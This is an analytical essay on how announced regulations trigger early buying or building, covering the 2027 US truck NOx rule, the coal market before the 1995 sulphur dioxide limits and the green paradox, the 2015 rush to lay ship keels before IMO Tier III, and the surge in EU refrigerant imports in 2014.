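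The truck industry commissioned ACT's 2022 study, according to *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* (Cooke, 2022). Cooke's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, was itself a sponsor of the ERM study that disputed pre-buys. Industry funding is a reason to discount ACT's estimate, but not to ignore its reasoning about price and profits.

### The rule in doubt

On March 12, 2025, EPA announced that it was re-evaluating the standard. The rule remained final, but truck makers "kissed the prebuy goodbye", as FleetOwner's *EPA27 isn’t dead yet. Will your fleet be prepared?* put it. In June, Vieth explained why the forecast had failed in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Goodbye, 2027 Truck Prebuy* (2025). Freight downturns typically last six to eight quarters, and this one was about to enter its thirteenth quarter. Profit margins at the big listed carriers were the worst since early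 2010. New tariffs were hurting the economy and raising truck prices. Carriers also had no reason to spend scarce money avoiding a rule that might never apply.

It is hard to tell how much doubt about the rule mattered by itself, because a carrier with no money cannot pre-buy even when a rule is certain. Vieth said that since June 2024, when the Supreme Court reduced the deference that courts give to agencies, ACT had thought the rule was probably doomed. Yet ACT did not materially change its forecasts until the first tariffs arrived, so its doubts about the rule apparently never affected its forecast of the rush.

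Brian Antonellis of Fleet Advantage, a firm that advises fleets on when to replace trucks, made a more moderate forecast. It came closest of all these forecasts to what happened. In mid-2025 he told Heavy Duty Trucking that manufacturers would probably drop the longer warranties but keep the new engines, which would add $8,000 to $10,000 to the price. He said this increase could still cause a modest pre-buy if freight improved over the next 12 to 18 months.

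### Orders from December 2025

In August 2025, 52 trucking associations asked EPA to delay the standard until 2031 (Fleet Maintenance, *Hard NOx news*). In November, EPA decided to keep the 2027 date but planned "major changes" to the rest of the rule (CCJ, *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*).

Orders doubled in December to 42,200, the most since October 2022. FTR told The Trucker that the increase probably reflected deferred orders and the early stages of a "modest" pre-buy. The effect of the news is easiest to see in December because freight demand was still soft and profits thin, but buyers were also encouraged by new truck tariffs that had just turned out milder than many feared. December orders were about 12,800 above their ten-year average, but total orders from September to December were still 22% lower than a year earlier.

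The table gives preliminary North American orders for Class 8 trucks. Figures marked "about" follow from the percentage changes that FTR reported.

| Period | FTR | ACT Research |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 20,300 | – |
| December 2025 | 42,200 | – |
| June 2026 | 30,500 | – |
| July 2026 | about 22,500 | 22,100 |
| August 2026 | 18,200 | 16,800 |
| September and October 2026 together | 35,100 | 32,400 |
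| November 2026 | 50,100 | 57,100 |

June's orders were 241% higher than a year earlier, but this overstates the change because fleets had ordered only about 8,900 trucks in June 2025. Orders were 68% above the ten-year average for June. The total was the second-largest for any June in FTR's records, according to The Trucker.

Many fleets were slow to accept that the date would hold. In May 2026 David Hillman, an executive at the truck maker International, called this "a bit of a dawning realization" for many of them in Truck News' *Low-NOx rules still coming in 2027, but key details remain in flux*. Some other fleets had told Heavy Duty Trucking at the start of the year that they were already doing something of a pre-buy.

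By late summer manufacturers had sold nearly all their production slots for 2026. FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* reported that orders scheduled for the second half of the year exceeded capacity by about 35,000 trucks. Dan Moyer, an analyst at FTR, called this the effective end of the pre-buy. August orders were therefore low mainly because few slots were left, rather than because buyers were scarce.

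Orders in September and October were about 22% lower than in the same months of 2025. By then fleets were choosing among 2027 trucks, and they put off ordering because the rule's final terms were uncertain and nobody knew what the trucks would cost. In 2025, fleets had been unsure whether the rule would arrive at all, which gave them less reason to buy pre-2027 trucks early. Either kind of uncertainty can produce a lull followed by a surge of delayed orders, which is easy to mistake for a rush.

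Class 8 truck orders in November more than doubled from a year earlier. ACT's count of 57,100 was a record, and FTR's count was its highest since September 2022, according to FleetOwner's *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*.

### How penalties limit the gain from buying early

EPA proposed its changes on July 9, 2026. The proposal would keep the 2027 date and the limit of 35 milligrams, and leave the warranty at 100,000 miles. EPA would also wait until 2030 to extend the period for which engines must meet the limit. According to Truck News' *EPA proposes tweaks to NOx rule, end of DEF deratements*, each manufacturer could build up to 5% of its output to the old requirements from 2027 to 2029. EPA estimated savings of up to $6,000 per truck. FreightWaves' *Proposed EPA change keeps NoX limits in place, impacts other truck regulations* reported that EPA believed the revised rule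 would retain 90% of the original reductions in nitrogen oxides.

The proposal would also let manufacturers sell engines that miss the limit if they pay a nonconformance penalty. EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later* (2026) explains that Congress created these penalties in 1977 for manufacturers that might fall behind on a demanding standard and have to leave the market. By law, the penalty must remove any competitive advantage from missing the standard and must rise over time. EPA has offered such penalties several times before, including for the 2004 standard.

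EPA sets the penalty by estimating what a manufacturer and its customers save when an engine does not comply. For the largest engines, it estimated an average saving of $6,202:

- $2,930 for parts
- $1,231 for overheads and profit
- $2,041 for the extra exhaust fluid a compliant truck uses over its life

The estimate was $6,781 for the manufacturers with the highest costs. The penalty also depends on how far an engine exceeds the limit. It would rise by about $90 per milligram just above the limit, then more slowly up to the higher estimate for the dirtiest engine allowed.

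FleetOwner reported a likely penalty of $6,000 to $7,000 per engine, against $8,000 to $12,000 for a compliant engine and exhaust system. A buyer who misses the deadline can choose the cheaper of the two. If C is the extra price of a compliant truck and N is the penalty that the manufacturer passes on, then

gain from buying early = min(C, N)

The gain from buying early is therefore at most about $6,000 to $7,000, even if a compliant truck costs $12,000 more. At the $1,000 a month in interest in the earlier invented example, ACT's original price rise of $25,000 would justify buying up to 25 months early, a rise of $12,000 up to 12 months, and a penalty of $6,500 up to six and a half months. Counting the extra exhaust fluid would make the compliant truck even more expensive, but would not change the maximum gain.

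The cap works only if buyers can get a truck with the old technology after the deadline. At least one manufacturer plans to sell only compliant trucks, and those that offer both kinds may charge more than the penalty if the old engines are scarce. Buyers also still gained by buying early. Dills (2026) reports in *Buy now?* that in September 2026 Carl Hergart, who plans engines at the truck maker Paccar, half-jokingly said there was no better time to buy because every option for 2027 would cost more.

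Buyers also could not be sure that the penalties would survive. To offer them, EPA must find that some manufacturer is likely to miss the standard for technological reasons, yet its analysis lists five manufacturers that have announced engines emitting 50 milligrams or less. Those levels are close enough to the limit that the finding could be challenged. In August, the Natural Resources Defense Council and seven other groups argued in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that the whole proposal was unlawful.

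The American Trucking Associations asked for the penalties and warned that the rushed timetable was likely to cause a pre-buy, according to The Trucker's *Heavy-duty truck NOx standards under fire by ATA*. EPA's timing also limited their effect, because it proposed them only in July 2026, when most of that year's build slots were taken. They probably had more influence on fleets' plans for 2027. Moyer had pointed out in June that low penalties would make it easier for manufacturers to move excess orders into the first half of 2027. The deadline would then work more like a moderate price rise than a ban on the old engines.

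### Full order books and a disappointing pre-buy

In August 2026, while order books were filling up, Fleet Maintenance's *As EPA27 approaches, fleets still fighting through regulatory fog* reported that the pre-buy had fizzled out. Bruce Stockton, a freight consultant, had ordered eight specialised heavy-haul trucks in late June, and the factory built them about four weeks later, which would have been unlikely with a long backlog. All eight arrived with parts missing, one of them without a hood, and Stockton concluded that manufacturers had not prepared for higher production.

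Eight unusual trucks are weak evidence about a market with more than 300,000 orders a year. But if Stockton was right about production, both reports could be accurate. Slots sell out when orders exceed planned output, so sold-out slots don't show that factories built an unusual number of trucks. Manufacturers that planned for a poor year need fewer orders to fill their slots, and the long uncertainty about the rule may have given them little reason to add workers and parts in time.

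An order reserves a place in the production schedule, and the buyer can usually cancel it, so orders can exceed deliveries. To avoid the new limit, a fleet needs a truck with an engine built under the old rules. Manufacturers could not fill all of the 35,000 orders beyond capacity in the second half of 2026 before the year ended, so buyers would have to cancel some and wait until 2027 for others.

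Shortages can also change when fleets order. During the Covid shortage, manufacturers allocated trucks according to how many each customer had taken the year before. Antonellis told Truck News in 2024 about a customer that wanted about 300 trucks in 2026. Fleet Advantage advised it to take 150 in 2025 and 150 in 2026 to protect its allocation. An analyst who saw only the 2025 order could mistake it for a purchase made early to avoid the standard.

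FTR counted 350,677 orders in the twelve months to August 2026. Its published percentage changes imply about 250,000 in the previous twelve months. Orders had been extremely low in mid-2025, and many fleets that postponed replacing trucks then would have ordered more in 2026 without any new standard. The increase of about 100,000 trucks therefore does not confirm ACT's forecast, even though it happens to match ACT's figure for the 2007 pre-buy.

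### Freight rates, old trucks and the rule

Carriers' finances recovered around the time the rule became more certain, so their effects are hard to separate. By the second quarter of 2026, profit margins at listed carriers were close to a three-year high. Carter Vieth, an ACT analyst quoted by FleetOwner, attributed the higher freight rates largely to a shrinking supply of drivers. He said stricter enforcement of driving-hours rules and new registration rules for carriers added to the effect.

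Fleets had also kept their trucks for longer during the downturn, but they needed new ones less urgently than the trucks' age suggests, because the trucks had been driven less. Stockton said that a four-year-old tractor that would normally have covered 450,000 miles might have covered only 330,000.

The November 2026 orders are the best evidence that these other causes mattered. Nearly all the 2026 slots were taken, so most orders in ACT's record month were for 2027 trucks, too late to avoid the higher prices. ACT attributed the record to delayed replacements, good freight rates and manufacturers' decision to take orders beyond the first quarter of 2027, and FTR added cheaper diesel. EPA had not settled the rule, so new certainty about its terms cannot explain the increase. Some fleets may have hurried to order old-technology engines while manufacturers still offered them, since Cummins planned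 only limited production of its new X15 engine from January and full production in the fourth quarter.

November's total also included orders that fleets had held back in the autumn. FTR's count averaged 28,400 a month from September to November, slightly below the roughly 30,400 a month from January to August, when buyers could still hope to beat the deadline. Orders are usually higher late in the year than in summer, so the similar averages probably mean that the first eight months included some early buying. These figures fit a modest pre-buy, which FTR suggested in December 2025, better than a record rush or no pre-buy.

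Orders for medium-duty trucks are more direct evidence of the rule's effect. They reached 22,800 in November, 40% more than a year earlier, and ACT said this was partly because dealers were building up stock before the rules changed.

### What the forecasters got wrong

ACT was right that a large pre-buy needs both a strong reason to buy and the money to do it. But it overestimated the price rise, projecting $20,000–$30,000, a figure that later fell to about $8,000–$12,000, and it expected carriers' profits to recover at least a year too early. It also treated the rule as nearly certain, although a new government could reopen it during the four-year notice period. FTR did not predict a rush in 2024, but it too expected strong demand for trucks over the next two to three years. Many fleets instead cut back their buying in 2025.

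By early December 2026, less than a month before the limit was due to apply, EPA had not issued the final rule. In July, the engine makers' association had said it was critical to have the rule by the end of the year (Lockridge, 2026, *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty*). Sales in 2027 will show whether Volvo was right to predict a big dip. FTR expected November's orders to keep factories busy into the second quarter, so any slump may come later in the year than it did in 2007.

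## Coal use before the 1995 US sulphur dioxide limits

In the truck cases, buyers hurried to avoid a higher price, but sellers can also have a reason to hurry. Owners of coal, oil and gas who expect a future rule to shrink their market may sell more before it begins, which would raise pollution. Economists call this the green paradox and first tested it on the US sulphur dioxide limits of 1995. Coal did become cheaper after Congress passed the limits, but the power plants that faced them bought no more coal overall, and the coal they bought was cleaner.

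### The Acid Rain Program

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Federal rules from the 1970s limited these emissions at new US power plants but not at most old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old plants running. In the summer of 1989, President George H. W. Bush's administration proposed closing this gap, and Bush signed the law on November 15, 1990. The goal was to cut annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*.

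Phase I began on January 1, 1995, a little over four years after the signing. It covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units, at 110 plants. Each unit received a set number of allowances each year, and its owner had to hand one over for every ton of sulphur dioxide the unit emitted. Owners could trade allowances or save them for later years. In 2000, Phase II extended the limits to all units of at least 25 megawatts and allowed about half as much sulphur dioxide for the same amount of fuel.

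A plant could escape the limits only by burning its coal before 1995. Stockpiling coal would not help, because owners needed allowances for whatever they burned afterwards. Congress based the allowances on fuel use in 1985–87, so no plant could earn more of them by burning extra coal after the announcement. A baseline in the early 1990s would have given plants a reason to burn more.

### The green paradox

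The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn set out the argument in *Public policies against global warming* (2008). The owner of a coal seam can mine a ton now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. The two choices pay equally well when

i = ΔP / (P − g)

Here i is the interest rate, P the price of coal, g the cost of mining a ton, and ΔP the expected price rise over the next year. Suppose a ton of coal sells for $50 and costs $40 to mine, and the interest rate is 8%. Mining it now earns $10, which grows to $10.80 in a year, so waiting is equally profitable only if the price rises by 80 cents.

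A law that will reduce future demand for coal lowers the price its owners expect to get later, so they sell more now. The extra supply lowers today's price, and users burn more coal. Owners stop bringing sales forward once today's price is low enough that waiting is just as profitable.

In an invented example with two periods, mines hold a total of 100 million tons of coal, and mining costs and interest are zero. In each period, users would buy 100 million tons if coal were free, and they buy one million tons less for every dollar a ton costs. Without a law, owners sell 50 million tons in each period at $50 a ton.

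Now suppose the government announces that tradable allowances will limit use in the second period to 30 million tons. Owners sell the other 20 million tons in the first period, which raises sales to 70 million tons and lowers the price to $30. In the second period users are willing to pay $70 a ton, but competition among owners keeps the price of coal at $30, so an allowance costs $40. Users still burn 100 million tons in total, and the law only causes 20 million of those tons to be burned earlier.

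Mining costs weaken this effect. If each ton costs $40 to mine, owners stop increasing first-period sales when the price falls to $40. They sell 10 million extra tons instead of 20 million and leave the other 10 million in the ground. If each ton costs $50 to mine, there is no rush, because owners would have made no profit on future sales and so lose nothing when the law reduces them.

Sinn thought extraction costs were usually small, and estimated them at about 15% of the oil price in 2006. But coal is far more plentiful than oil and accounts for about two-thirds of the carbon in the world's fossil fuel reserves. Its owners probably earn less from scarcity, so one would expect a smaller rush for coal than for oil.

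### Prices, quantities and sulphur

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) carried out the first empirical test of Sinn's argument in *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*. If the argument applied, coal should have become cheaper after the 1990 law, and plants should have bought more of it and shifted towards high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most to lose in 1995. In their 2012 working paper, Di Maria and colleagues used monthly federal records of coal deliveries to power plants from 1986 to 1994.

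They measured prices on the spot market, where plants buy at the current price instead of under a long-term contract. After adjusting for coal quality, transport costs and other factors, they found prices were about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in 1987–89. The discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%.

The general fall in prices is weaker evidence because the estimate does not compare affected buyers with an unaffected group or adjust for the recession that began in 1990. Prices were also back to about their 1987–89 level by 1993–94. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993 caused the recovery, but prices rose further in 1994.

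The larger sulphur discount is harder to dismiss, because anything that lowered all coal prices equally would not affect it. But the price of high-sulphur coal would fall whether mines were rushing to sell it or plants were buying less of it to prepare for the limits. Plants would buy more of it only in the first case.

Di Maria and colleagues tested for changes in the quantity of coal purchased by comparing Phase I plants with other coal plants in the same states. The two groups' purchases had moved in parallel before the law. The researchers rejected a nationwide comparison because nearly all Phase I plants were east of the Mississippi and their purchases were already following a different trend from those elsewhere. The same-state comparison would miss any increase in coal use that cheaper coal could have caused in both groups, but the other plants' purchases showed no break after the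 announcement either.

The table shows how purchases by Phase I plants changed from 1986, relative to the other plants. Coal is measured by its heat content, in British thermal units (Btu).

| Year | Difference in coal bought | Difference in sulphur in spot purchases, pounds per million Btu |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | −1% | −0.15 |
| 1992 | +3% | −0.19 |
| 1993 | −7% | −0.17 |
| 1994 | −9% | −0.21 |

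None of the yearly differences in quantity is statistically distinguishable from zero. Together they add up to a shortfall of about 1.7 months of normal purchases. The margins of error do not rule out an increase of more than 10% in 1991 or 1992, but they do rule out one of more than about 3% in 1994. A moderate rush soon after the announcement is therefore possible. Under Sinn's argument, a rush would be expected then, because owners gain by selling more as soon as they learn of a rule.

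The sulphur results contradict the prediction more clearly. By 1991, the coal that Phase I plants were buying on the spot market had roughly 5% to 7% less sulphur than expected from the comparison. This suggests that plants preparing for the limits caused at least part of the larger discount for high-sulphur coal.

Total sulphur dioxide emissions from the units in Phase I also fell early, from 9.7 million tons in 1990 to 8.0 million in 1994 and 5.3 million in 1995, according to the Energy Information Administration's *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments*. Nearly 40% of the reduction came before the limits applied. The figures probably overstate early action by the plants that had to comply, because they include 174 units that owners chose to add, and owners had good reason to choose ones that were already cleaner.

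Emissions from all other units rose from 5.9 million to 6.3 million tons between 1990 and 1994. According to the Energy Information Administration's figures, they had risen faster in the late 1980s, so the later increase is not a sign of a rush before Phase II.

### Why cheaper coal did not cause a surge

In this period power plants bought 80% to 90% of their coal under long-term contracts averaging about ten years. The contracts gave plants a steady supply and stopped either side from demanding better terms once the other had invested. Both sides largely kept to them even when spot prices changed. If a plant buys 15% of its coal on the spot market, increasing those purchases by half raises its total by only 7.5%.

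Di Maria and colleagues found some direct evidence that contracts affected how much coal plants bought. Phase I plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their total purchases by 14% to 17% relative to other Phase I plants. This put their purchases about 8% to 13% above those of the comparison plants. Over the whole notice period, that difference would equal four to six months of their normal purchases.

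That result may exaggerate the effect of cheap coal. A plant that needs more coal for any reason will usually buy the extra on the spot market, which can push it over the 40% line. The result was similar when they counted only plants above the line in every year, which makes this explanation less likely. But they did not allow for a general increase in coal use among heavy spot buyers, including those outside Phase I.

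Contracts also slowed the move to cleaner coal. Across all purchases, including those under contract, sulphur content did not clearly fall until 1993, two years later than on the spot market. By then several plants had renegotiated their contracts to get cleaner coal.

Many plants also had little room to burn more coal, because coal plants usually ran close to full capacity at all hours. Expanding an ageing plant for four years of cheaper fuel made little sense. Di Maria and colleagues expected plants in states without nuclear power to have more room to expand, since they did not compete with nuclear plants to supply the steady part of demand. Their estimates suggested this but were too imprecise to confirm it.

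State regulation weakened the incentive further. States set electricity prices according to each plant's costs, so owners had less to gain from cheap fuel than they would have had in an open market. Some states also required owners to submit plans in advance for meeting the 1995 limits. Plants in those states cut the sulphur in their spot purchases by a further 0.15 to 0.26 pounds per million Btu, probably because their owners wanted to be sure the plans would work.

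Early compliance was also often cheap. Railway deregulation had lowered the cost of moving low-sulphur coal from the western states, and the Energy Information Administration estimated that switching to it could cost as little as $113 per ton of sulphur dioxide removed, compared with $322 for equipment that cleans the exhaust. The low cost reduced the gain from rushing to beat the deadline, much as fuel savings did before the 2014 truck standard.

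### Later tests of the green paradox

In *Introductory Comment—The Green Paradox* (2015), Sinn argued that fear of climate policy explained why fossil fuel prices had not risen since the 1980s. Many other things affect prices over three decades, and Sinn acknowledged that there had been very little empirical research. Later studies have tried to isolate the effect of particular policies.

The clearest evidence concerns the Waxman-Markey bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions, which the House of Representatives passed in 2009 but which never became law. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compares daily changes in the price of oil futures (contracts for later delivery) with the price of a bet that Congress would pass such a law by the end of 2010. Its estimates imply that moving from no chance of passage to certainty would have lowered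 oil futures prices by 3.4%. Copper and aluminium futures, which also depend on economic growth, showed no such response, so fears of a weaker economy probably do not explain the result.

Norman and Schlenker calculate that passing the bill would have raised current world oil consumption by 2%. The debate, during which the odds of passage never exceeded 57%, raised consumption by only about one day's worth in total. These quantities are derived from the price changes and are less certain than the prices, because the Acid Rain Program shows that users may not respond much to cheaper fuel.

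*Green expectations* (Lemoine 2017) found that coal futures rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010. Lemoine estimated that the prospect of a law had already added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2% of a year's US emissions, and attributed the price response to coal storage. The price change is hard to interpret because the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the same week. Norman and Schlenker use a year and a half of daily changes rather than a single event, and their oil results point in the same direction.

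Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, estimated that climate policy cut investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. They explain this with a model in which producing fuel requires expensive equipment that lasts for many years. A company that expects demand to fall buys less equipment straight away, so output declines and prices rise before the policy begins, which is the opposite of what the green paradox predicts.

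Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues studied about 100 fossil fuel companies in *Burn now or never?* and reached a different conclusion. Companies whose managers and analysts talked more about climate change on earnings calls invested 30% to 40% more after the 2015 Paris Agreement than companies that discussed it less. Adolfsen and colleagues object that the other study used companies outside the energy industry for comparison. Oil prices had fallen sharply around the time of the agreement, which hurt oil producers and helped companies that buy fuel.

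That objection is fair, but comparing fossil fuel companies only with each other can't show whether the industry as a whole invested more. The more exposed companies could have invested more than their rivals while total investment fell. Both results can therefore be true, and neither directly measures how much extra fuel anyone burned.

The length of notice may also matter. Adolfsen and colleagues describe simulations, published by Bauer and colleagues in 2018, in which falling investment usually outweighed early extraction. Early extraction, known as the green paradox, mattered more when climate policies were weak and gave more than ten years' notice. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) likewise finds at most a small early increase in extraction when simulating a gradually rising carbon price.

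More recent evidence suggests that the response varies by policy. *Climate policies and the extractive investments of oil and gas firms* (Le Lann, 2026) found that companies with oil and gas fields in their home country invested more in extraction when governments strengthened renewable energy subsidies. European companies of this kind made lasting cuts to this investment when governments committed to phasing out fossil fuel heating. Higher carbon prices led international companies based in Europe and North America to invest less in extraction, but only briefly.

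## Ship keels and refrigerant stocks before emissions limits

Power plants could not escape the 1995 sulphur dioxide limits by storing coal, but two later rules were easier to avoid by acting early. One exempted any ship if the shipyard laid its keel before the deadline, even if the yard finished the ship years later. The other capped new sales of refrigerant gases but let companies keep using gas they had already imported. Relative to normal activity, the rushes to lay keels and import gas were both larger than the rush to buy trucks before 2007.

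### What counts as building a ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, limits nitrogen oxides from ship engines in three tiers. Tier II, for ships built from 2011, is 20% below the Tier I limit. Tier III is 80% below Tier I but applies only in emission control areas, where most ships meet it by treating their exhaust with urea. IMO members adopted Tier III in 2008 and designated a control area off North America in March 2010. Tier III took effect there on January 1, 2016, so shipowners had almost six years' notice.

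Under IMO rules, a ship's build date is the day when the yard lays the keel or reaches "a similar stage of construction". The second phrase matters because modern yards assemble ships from large steel blocks. *MPC90* (2007) is an interpretation of the phrase by IACS, the association of societies that inspect and certify ships. It requires that construction identifiable with a specific ship has begun and that workers have assembled at least 50 tonnes or 1% of the ship's estimated structural mass, whichever is less. IADC Lexicon's *Similar Stage of Construction* traces the same wording to the 2008 amendments. For a ship with 20,000 tonnes of structure, 50 tonnes is 0.25%, and the definition sets no deadline for completing the rest.

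The saving far exceeded the cost of 50 tonnes of steelwork. In December 2015 the shipping analysts Clarksons put the price of exhaust treatment at about $1.5 million for a medium-sized tanker and up to $4 million for a very large one (*NOx Another Tier Of IMO Emission Regulations*, Maritimes.gr, 2015).

Suppose, as an invented figure, that the first 50 tonnes cost $100,000 to assemble. Laying a keel early then pays if

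p × S > k

where p is the chance that the keel becomes a ship whose owner values the exemption, S is the saving and k is the cost of the keel. With a saving of $1.5 million, the yard breaks even if one keel in 15 becomes such a ship. With $4 million, one in 40 is enough.

Waiting also costs little, since holding a $100,000 keel at 8% interest costs $8,000 a year. In the earlier truck example, interest used up the gain in eight months, but here it would take more than a century. The number of ships people hoped to build therefore limited this rush more than the cost of acting early did.

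TradeWinds reported that shipbuilders in China and Japan had placed up to 200 orders with themselves before the end of 2015, intending to sell the exempt ships later.

### Keels laid in 2015

The best data come from *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023), which the United States submitted to the IMO. EPA matched cargo and cruise ships that entered US ports in 2021 with the dates their keels were laid. The table covers only those ships.

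| Year | Keels laid | Ships completed | Completed ships with keels from at least two calendar years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 465 | 519 | 57% |
| 2014 | 535 | 454 | 26% |
| 2015 | 2,150 | 621 | 20% |
| 2016 | 8 | 585 | 15% |
| 2017 | 24 | 532 | 99% |
| 2018 | 104 | 366 | 92% |
| 2019 | 151 | 490 | 73% |
| 2020 | 184 | 410 | 64% |
| 2021 | 17 | 271 | 45% |

Yards laid an average of 576 keels a year for these ships from 2010 to 2014. In 2015 they laid 1,574 more than that average, which equals about 33 months of normal activity. The counts are yearly, so they do not show how many keels were laid in the last weeks of 2015.

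The baseline is rough. The count rose from 146 in 2003 to 642 in 2004, then fell to 213 in 2005, so keel-laying can jump for other reasons. The count also reached 961 in 2010, the last year before Tier II, which looks like a smaller rush of the same kind. Many ships completed in 2012 and 2013 had keels laid at least two years earlier, as one would expect if yards were working through a backlog. Even so, the 2015 figure is more than double any other year's.

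The list of ships that visited the United States includes almost no keels from 2016 and 2017, which exaggerates the slump. A ship with a 2017 keel and a Tier II engine could not legally operate off North America, so it would be missing from the list even if it traded elsewhere. The list also omits keels that never became ships. Some speculative keels may have ended that way, in which case even more were laid in 2015 than the list shows.

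There was no comparable surge in completions. Yards finished 621 of these ships in 2015 and 585 in 2016, so they laid the first piece of each ship early but built the rest at roughly the usual pace.

Total ship orders would have been just as misleading, because they showed no sign of a rush. They fell 40% in 2015, according to eShipTrading's *Vessel Ordering Down 40% in 2015*, and orders for bulk carriers fell 68%. But tanker orders rose 14%, and container lines ordered heavily even though idle capacity had grown almost sixfold during the year. The Maritime Executive's *Record High for Idle Container Ships* attributed many of those orders to Tier III. MarineLink put the value of container ship orders at $20.2 billion, 98% more than in 2014. In the 2026 truck market, by contrast, orders probably overstated how many extra trucks factories delivered.

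### How long the exempt ships kept arriving

In *Perceived shortcomings of regulation 13 of MARPOL Annex VI* (2024), Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States reported that yards were still building ships in 2022 and later on keels laid in 2015. Of the 2,654 ships in the US data completed from 2016 to 2021, only 488 (18%) had keels laid in 2016 or later.

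This rush slowed the arrival of cleaner ships. In 2021, ships with keels laid in 2016 or later made about 5% of the port entrances that EPA studied, while ships with keels laid in 2015 alone made 15%. In 2015, ships with similarly recent keels had made 18% of entrances.

The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach (the San Pedro Bay Ports) had anticipated the problem. Their *Bay Wide Ocean-Going Vessel International Maritime Organization Tier Forecast 2015-2050* (2017) counted about 1,430 exempt keels for ships not delivered until after 2015. More than 1,200 of these ships were not yet under construction in the third quarter of 2016. These counts were probably too low. Later US data include 1,507 ships with 2015 keels that yards completed from 2017 to 2021, and the data cover only ships that visited the United States in a single year.

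The ports did not expect Tier III ships to make at least half of all calls until sometime between the mid-2030s and the late 2040s. Their forecast assumed that most existing ships would last 30 years and that owners would use them before paying for Tier III ones. Container lines also tend to put new ships on the Asia-Europe route first and move them to the US West Coast later. The ports chose assumptions that would delay the cleaner ships, to avoid overstating the gain in air quality. The keel rush was not the main reason for the late dates. The forecast left the unbuilt keels out of the fleet that could serve the ports, and including them would have pushed the dates back further.

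The exempt ships' effect on pollution is harder to judge. Each adds less than the gap between the two standards suggests, because Tier III ships have also performed poorly. EPA estimated that Tier III ships spent 38% of their time in the North American and Caribbean control areas at engine loads too low for the usual exhaust treatment to work. In the North Sea and Baltic, European researchers found that only about a third of measured emissions from Tier III ships were within the limit.

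The sulphur limit in the same North American waters applied to every ship, whatever its age, so owners could not avoid it by building early. From 2015, ships there had to burn fuel with no more than 0.10% sulphur or achieve the same result another way. In one of the studies that the United States cited, fine particles from heavy ship fuel fell by an average of 79% at the coastal monitoring sites.

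### Why regulators missed it, and what they changed

Some officials had expected owners to avoid Tier III by sending older ships to North America. The eight governments reported that owners did this less than expected, and that yards laid "massive numbers of keels" instead. They blamed part of the failure on a 2014 amendment by IMO members. The original plan would have required ships built from 2016 onwards to meet Tier III in every control area, including those designated later. The amendment gave each future area its own, later starting date.

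That explains why so few owners fitted Tier III equipment after 2016, since a new Tier II ship could still work almost anywhere outside North America. It explains the rush to lay keels less well, because under the original plan a 2015 keel would have been even more valuable, exempting a ship in every future control area too. The more basic mistake was tying the limit to keel laying, a cheap first step in building a ship.

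The San Pedro Bay ports predicted in 2017 that shipyards would also lay a backlog of keels before each new control area took effect. The prediction held for the Baltic and North Seas, where Tier III applied to keels laid from January 1, 2021. Among ships above 5,000 gross tons built in 2021 and 2022, only 21% had keels from 2021 or later and Tier III certificates. Some lag between keel laying and completion is normal, but in the US data about 55% of ships completed in 2014 and 2015 had keels from those two years.

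IMO members have since tried two remedies. For the Norwegian Sea they replaced the keel date with three dates, which appear in the legal text that the IMO (2026) published. Tier III applies if

- the owner signs the building contract on or after March 1, 2026;
- there is no contract and the yard lays the keel on or after September 1, 2026; or
- the yard delivers the ship on or after March 1, 2030.

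The North-East Atlantic will have the same test, with dates of January 1, 2027, July 1, 2027 and January 1, 2031, according to DNV (2026), a classification society. According to an earlier DNV notice, *New ECAS for the Canadian Arctic, Norwegian Sea and North-East Atlantic Ocean*, owners can no longer escape the limit by laying keels early. They can still sign contracts early, which takes less work than assembling 50 tonnes of steel. A real contract commits a buyer to a whole ship, but the yards that ordered ships from themselves in 2015 had contracts without an outside buyer. The delivery date is the stronger protection, because it stops anyone from using an old contract or keel indefinitely.

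For the Canadian Arctic, IMO members still used the keel-laying date to decide which ships the rule covers, but they left little time to exploit it. They adopted the rule on October 4, 2024, and it covers ships with keels laid from January 1, 2025, fourteen months before the rule took effect. Yards had less than three months after adoption to lay keels outside the rule, although Canada's proposal had been public since early 2024.

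### Refrigerant imports in 2014

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, and most are powerful greenhouse gases. On April 16, 2014, the European Union adopted a regulation that limited HFC sales from January 1, 2015 and would lower the limit by 79% by 2030. The limit is measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, which weights each gas by its warming effect.

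HFCs placed on the EU market before 2015 needed no quota, even if the importer sold them years later. An importer could place the gas on the market by clearing it through customs. HFCs keep in storage, as do the AI chips that companies buy ahead of export controls.

The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015) put bulk imports of HFCs in 2014 at 122,781 tonnes, about 90% more than in 2013. Imports alone overstate the rush, because EU production fell by 15% and exports rose. A better measure is the amount placed on the market, which stayed between 170 million and 201 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent every year from 2007 to 2013, then jumped to 272 million in 2014. The excess was about 95 million tonnes over the seven-year average, or 103 million over the 2013 level, equal to 6.4 or 7.3 months of normal sales.

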